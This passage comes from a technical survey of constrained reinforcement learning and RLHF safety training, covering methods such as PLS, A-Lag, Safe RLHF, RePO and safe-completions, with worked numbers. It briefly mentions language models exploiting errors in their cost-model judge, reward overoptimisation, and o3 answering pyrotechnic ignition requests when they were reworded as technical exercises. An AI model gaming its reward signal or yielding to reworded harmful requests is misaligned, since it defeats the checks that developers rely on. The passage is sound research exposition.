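PLS met both cost limits, 20 and 40, on all nine tasks. The same kind of CDT with the obvious targets exceeded the limit of 20 on two tasks and the limit of 40 on one. PLS changes only the targets, so its search for them must account for the difference. In the three circle tasks, the robots used most of the higher limit and earned clearly more reward. In the tasks with speed limits, they had little to gain from a higher cost limit.

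The running ant's return fell from 0.78 to 0.70 when the limit rose from 20 to 40. The targets found for the limit of 20 would also have satisfied the limit of 40, so the second search missed a better pair of targets. PLS guarantees near-optimal targets for a given policy only after enough evaluations, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy itself is near-optimal.

The designer has to supply the first safe targets. Wachi and colleagues set the cost target between 0 and 5 for every task, but the return target depended on the task, for example 250 to 300 for the circling ant and 700 to 750 for the running one. They consider safe targets easy to find because the designer can choose low ones. That seems likely to work in most cases, though the actual cost can exceed even a low target. The designer also needs episodes recorded before training, and collecting them may have involved accidents.

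### Limits and weights as inputs

Another way to handle many limits is to give the policy the limit as an input. The algorithm varies the limit during training, and the networks learn what to do and what results to expect at each one. Yao and colleagues took this approach in constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), which they introduced in 2023. According to Wachi and colleagues, CCPO also estimates values for limits it hasn't trained on.

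A network trained on a few limits can fall short of the best return at limits between them. Suppose the parcel robot has learned the best policies for limits of 0.05 and 0.20, with returns of 5.5 and 9. For a limit of 0.10, a network that interpolates would use the first policy in two episodes out of three and the second policy in the other. The average cost would be 0.10, as required, but the return would be about 6.7. The best return at this limit is 8, because the front bends there. Training on more limits would reduce this shortfall.

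A network that takes the limit as an input can still exceed it. Wachi and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested the constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC), which learns from recorded episodes how the agent's behaviour should change with the limit. CCAC exceeded a limit of 20 on five of the nine tasks and a limit of 40 on four. With the running drone, its cost was 7.6 times the limit of 20.

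Multi-objective methods are designed to learn the whole Pareto front. One common design gives the policy a weight $w$ between return and cost as an input, and another trains a separate policy for each of several weights. The designer then picks a policy based on the resulting returns and costs. SORL also starts from two objectives but commits to one trade-off during training.

With a policy that takes $w$ as input, the parcel robot's designer would see the three gaits and could choose the medium one because switching to the fast one gains little. As with a fixed penalty, no weight selects one particular mixture of gaits. The range of weights also matters. With a grid of 100, 200 and 300, the designer would find only the slow gait, and the task would appear to have no trade-off.

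The designer now sees the consequences of each limit before choosing one, so doesn't need to know the right limit before training. But measuring the points on the plot raises the same problems as searching for a cost limit, because tests on a real robot can cause accidents and a simulator can give inaccurate results.

### Adjusting the multiplier on an unfamiliar task

A policy that handles many budgets in training may still exceed its budget when the task changes. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that adapt to a new task without changing their networks. In the basic method, called Safe AD, the policy is a transformer that receives its earlier episodes on the task, the return still to be reached and the budget left in the episode. It learns to improve from one episode to the next by imitating a teacher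 that does so.

Training for many budgets requires recorded examples with many budgets. Kwon and colleagues compared teachers that always started with the largest budget with teachers that drew a random budget for each training history. In a grid world with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, training Safe AD on the fixed budget instead of varied budgets lowered its final return by 0.167 and raised its cost per episode by about 0.8. In two navigation tasks, varied budgets almost doubled the return. Their effect on cost was mixed outside the grid world, and they raised the cost for a point robot looking for a goal.

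Their second change, A-Lag, adds a Lagrange multiplier that works after training. An extra output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action, and the multiplier makes costly actions less likely:

$$\pi_\lambda(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda\,\hat c(a)}$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ here is unrelated to SORL's shaping factor. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predicted costs of 2, 0.5 and 0. At $\lambda=1$, the probabilities become about 0.15, 0.40 and 0.44. Every action keeps a nonzero probability, so A-Lag doesn't need a cut-off for single actions.

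The multiplier starts at zero on each new task. After each episode the program updates it from the episode's cost $G_c$ and the budget $B_0$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\Big(\lambda+\eta\,\frac{G_c-B_0}{B_{\max}},\;0,\;\lambda_{\max}\Big)$$

In the grid world, $\eta$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are both 1 and the largest budget $B_{\max}$ is 15. An episode with a cost of 8 and a budget of 5 therefore raises $\lambda$ by 0.2.

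The upper bound $\lambda_{\max}$ needed a search for each environment. Kwon and colleagues tried fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1000 on training tasks and took the largest up to which the return stayed above 75 per cent of its unpenalised value. This gave a bound of 1 in the grid world, 10 for a car looking for a goal and for a running cheetah, and 30 for the point robot and a running ant. They also set the step size $\eta$ equal to this bound. In choosing 75 per cent, the designer fixes a trade-off between return and safety in advance, but unlike a penalty weight, this percentage doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

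A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final return in four. Its return was 5 to 7 per cent lower in three of these and 18 per cent lower with the ant. A-Lag did not have both a higher return and a lower rate of violations in any of the five.

The mean cost doesn't show how often each method exceeded its budget, or by how much. With the ant, A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18 per cent of episodes, by about 12 on average, and Safe AD in 36 per cent, by about 6. Averaged over all episodes, the excess was about 2.2 for both. In this environment the multiplier made A-Lag's violations rarer but larger, and the average excess was lower, at 1.56, when the multiplier was held at zero. This may be partly because the network predicts only the cost of the next step, so the multiplier can't discourage an action that looks harmless but leads to high costs later.

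Kwon and colleagues also tested a CDT, which received its targets once at the start of the input instead of at every step. On the two running tasks, where the robots faced speed limits absent from the training data, the CDT exceeded its budget by an average of 20 and 41 per episode, compared with 2.5 and 2.2 for Safe AD. Even if a policy can follow its targets on a familiar task, its ability to do so therefore needs checking again on a new one.

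### Numbers left to the designer

Every method in this section requires the designer to choose some numbers. The table omits ordinary training settings, such as network size.

| Method | What adjusts automatically | What the designer still sets |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SAC-Lag | $\varepsilon$, the multiplier and the randomness of actions | Starting multiplier, safety discount, objective for $\varepsilon$, learning rates |
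| Simmer | The budget during training | Target budget, starting budget, schedule, largest change, controller gains or learning settings |
| SPOT | The estimate of the threshold | Pessimism or the blend $\tau$, window, confidence level, step sizes |
| Resilient constrained learning | The amount by which the limit loosens | Original limit, price of exceeding it |
| PLS | The targets for return and cost | Limit, first safe targets, accepted failure probability, settings of the Gaussian processes |
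| Constraint-conditioned policies | The behaviour for each limit | Limits used in training, limit in operation |
| Pareto-front methods | The policies along the front | Range and spacing of the weights, final choice of a policy |
| A-Lag | The multiplier between episodes | Budget, requested return, range of training budgets, rule for $\lambda_{\max}$, step size |

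## Limits, weights and products in the training of language models

Chatbot developers face a similar choice between safety and usefulness, because a chatbot that answers every question will sometimes help people do harm, and one that refuses every question is useless. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, and a whole answer counts as one action, so the return is the answer's score.

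### A cost limit for answers

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated harmlessness as a constraint. Their annotators labelled each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and labels. As in the preference-based method of Li, Ruan and Geng, a cost of 0 marks the border between safe and harmful, and an answer with cost $C$ is safe with probability $\sigma(-C)$.

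Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ enforces the limit, which the paper writes as $-d$. The algorithm divides the combined objective by $1+\nu$, so a large multiplier doesn't make the updates too large.

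The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Human annotators judged 53.08 per cent of its answers to the test prompts harmful before this training and 2.45 per cent afterwards. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The cost model gives an answer with a cost of 0 a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and one with a cost of −3 a 95 per cent chance. Between rounds, the researchers also added adversarial prompts and retrained the reward and cost models, so the results don't show how much the stricter limit contributed.

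In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues tested fixed penalty weights more directly, using 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the model still improved less than with the adjusted multiplier, as measured by how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's. The useful range therefore covered less than a factor of ten. The paper's main experiments include no matching test of the limit.

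### How very safe answers offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of setting a limit on average cost, called safety compensation. Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0, even though the second answer has less than a 1 per cent chance of being safe according to the cost model.

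While the average cost is below the limit, the multiplier decreases for every answer, including the harmful one. If the model lowers the cost of its first answer from −10 to −20, that answer is hardly any safer, since its estimated chance of being safe was already above 99.99 per cent. But the average cost drops by 5, which leaves room for more harm in other answers. A robot can also offset a fall in one episode by not falling in another, but its cost can't go below zero.

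Peng and colleagues therefore count only the harmful part of each cost:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R-\nu\,\max(C,0)\big]$$

In the example, the average harmful part is 2.5, and making the first answer safer doesn't reduce it. Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) trains only for helpfulness on safe answers and applies the penalty only to harmful ones. This amounts to a limit of 0 on each answer. Such a limit would rule out every gait for the parcel robot, but a language model can almost always meet it by refusing.

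The average of $\max(C,0)$ can't be negative, so no policy can be strictly below the new limit, and the usual duality theory no longer applies. The penalty in RePO never falls during training. The designer has to choose an upper bound for it and two factors that scale reward and cost.

The table shows the results for two small models. The same cost model guided training and evaluated the answers. GPT-4 evaluated answers to a partly different set of prompts.

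| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
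| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, the average cost of Llama3.2-3B was far below 0, yet 23 per cent of its answers were harmful. RePO did better on this model, but its average cost was also much lower, so part of its lead may come from stronger overall pressure to lower cost. The two Alpaca models are easier to compare because their average costs were close. Of their answers, 3.9 per cent were harmful with RePO and 9.4 per cent with Safe RLHF.

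### Confidence in the average

Another problem with an average limit is that the designer can only estimate the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a test after training. They set some prompts aside, measure the cost of the trained model's answers to them, and compute an upper bound on the true average:

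$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost of $m$ answers, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error, and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. During training it uses a more pessimistic version of the same bound, so that the model is more likely to pass the final check.

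The bound guards against a lucky sample, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose half of 1,000 test answers have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so at $\delta=0.05$ the upper bound is about −2.1. With a limit of 0, the model passes even though half of its answers are harmful.

Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons, without the safe and harmful labels. A comparison depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would not change how well the model fits the comparisons, but it could turn a pass into a failure. The designer therefore has to work out what a limit of 0 means for each cost model.

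Later methods change other parts of this scheme. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the adjusted multiplier to models that take images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That paper's own method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

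### Searching for the thresholds

A limit can also protect against errors in the reward model. The reward model's score only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained to maximise it for too long starts to write worse answers, such as wordy ones. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the score at which quality starts to fall, which it calls the proxy point, as a threshold.

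They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the words of a reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as a proxy for human judgement. As either reward increased, this average first rose and then fell.

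The two proxy points also depended on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the quality scores from their runs, and its highest point differed from the pair of thresholds they had found by studying each reward alone. Using the thresholds from the surface gave better results. The most successful version of their method kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while holding both rewards at their thresholds.

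Finding these thresholds took about ten training runs. With thresholds 10 per cent lower, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. Thresholds 10 per cent higher also gave worse results, because the model raised the rewards past the point where they were useful. The competing method with fixed weights was also tuned over ten runs, so the constrained method did better in a fair comparison but needed just as much tuning.

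Moskovitz and colleagues then moved the search into a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, a simple hill-climbing method, to choose a set of thresholds, trained the model until it reached them, measured the quality and repeated the process with a new set. This run took 256,000 steps, twice as many as an ordinary one, and ended with strong results. In one example, though, the search stopped at a local maximum. They also warn that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the starting values may already have been reasonable.

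The search needs the quality score that the reward models approximate, which in practice means pausing training to ask people. Setting a safety limit is harder, because human ratings of quality don't determine how many harmful answers are acceptable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the constrained method as a baseline, and finding the proxy point there also required earlier training runs.

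### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI combined the two goals without a limit or an explicit weight when it trained GPT-5. OpenAI had trained earlier models such as o3 either to answer a safety-related prompt fully or to refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 answered a request for details on igniting a pyrotechnic charge when it read like a technical exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

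The newer method scores the answer instead of classifying the request. One reward model gives a safety score $s$ between 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy and 1 for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1, which can be high for a direct answer or for a refusal that offers good alternatives. The reward is the product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

For positive rewards, SORL's rescaled reward has the same form when its shaping factor is 1, with $1-Q_{\text{safe}}$ as the safety score.

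Suppose someone asks a question whose answer could help with research or an attack, and the model can reply in four ways. The table uses invented scores to compare the product with the weighted sum $h+ws$ at three weights.

| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Sum, $w=0.5$ | Sum, $w=1$ | Sum, $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | **1.15** | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.54** | 1.05 | **1.50** | 3.30 |
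| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.40 | **3.40** |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 3.10 |

The product selects the overview. The sum selects the full instructions if $w$ is below 0.67, the overview between 0.67 and 2, and the refusal with alternatives above 2. A cut-off that picks the most helpful reply with a high enough safety score selects the full instructions when set at up to 0.3, the overview up to 0.9, and the refusal with alternatives above 0.9. As with a safety critic's risk threshold, a small scoring error near the cut-off can change which reply it selects.

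The product can also select a reply that no weighted sum would. If the overview scored 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, its product would be 0.44, still the highest. For the overview to have the highest weighted sum, $w$ would have to be both above 0.9, to beat the full instructions, and below 0.75, to beat the refusal.

The product still contains a hidden setting, though, because it is the case $k=1$ of the more general formula $h\cdot s^k$. In the table, the full instructions score highest if $k$ is below about 0.5, and the refusal with alternatives scores highest if $k$ is above about 3.9. The result also depends on the scoring rules. If they gave the overview a safety score of 0.6 instead of 0.9, its product would fall to 0.36 and the refusal would score highest. The designer therefore still has to decide how many points to deduct for a borderline violation, even without setting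 a weight.

The product also limits how much a severe violation can count, because the reward for one is 0, the same as for a useless reply. Suppose the model can't predict whether its full instructions will get a safety score of 1 or 0. The expected product for these instructions equals the probability of a 1, so it is higher than the reward for the refusal with alternatives whenever this probability exceeds 0.4. The model would therefore learn to give full instructions even when more than half of such replies would be severe violations. With a weighted sum, the probability would have to exceed 0.8 at $w=3$ and 0.97 at $w=20$. Changing the exponent in the product wouldn't help, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. A negative reward for severe violations would help, but the designer would have to choose its size.

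Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one with safe-completion training and one with refusal training. Human reviewers judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of cases and the other model's in 30 per cent; the rest were ties. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, with o3, which had refusal training. Reviewers judged 90 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85 per cent of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56 per cent of cases and o3 in 32 per cent.

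The remaining violations also tended to be milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3. However, the two production models differ in many other ways. In the controlled comparison, safety got slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, which the researchers attribute to less severe violations.

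These results support the method as a whole, which also changed the example answers used to train the model before reinforcement learning. The main experiments don't compare the product with a sum or a cut-off, so they don't show how much the product itself contributed.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

A simulator can record whether a robot has fallen, but a language model's training relies on a learned judge, called a cost model, to estimate how harmful an answer is. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified between 85 and 96 per cent of test answers correctly, and a judge with that error rate can't establish on its own that fewer than one answer in a hundred is harmful. The language model may also learn to exploit the judge's errors. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did, although differences in the prompts may explain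 part of the gap.

A harmful answer during training usually hurts no one directly, because it goes only to the scoring models and perhaps some annotators. Developers also provoke such answers on purpose to find weaknesses. As with a simulated robot, searching for a limit or a weight is therefore mostly harmless, though it requires paid labelling as well as computing time. The search could cause harm if the model could act on outside systems during training.

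The harm comes after release, when users choose the prompts. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the average meets the limit when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If three quarters of the prompts were of the second kind, the same model would have an average cost of 1.25 and break the limit. A user who sends only prompts of the second kind would get a harmful answer every time.
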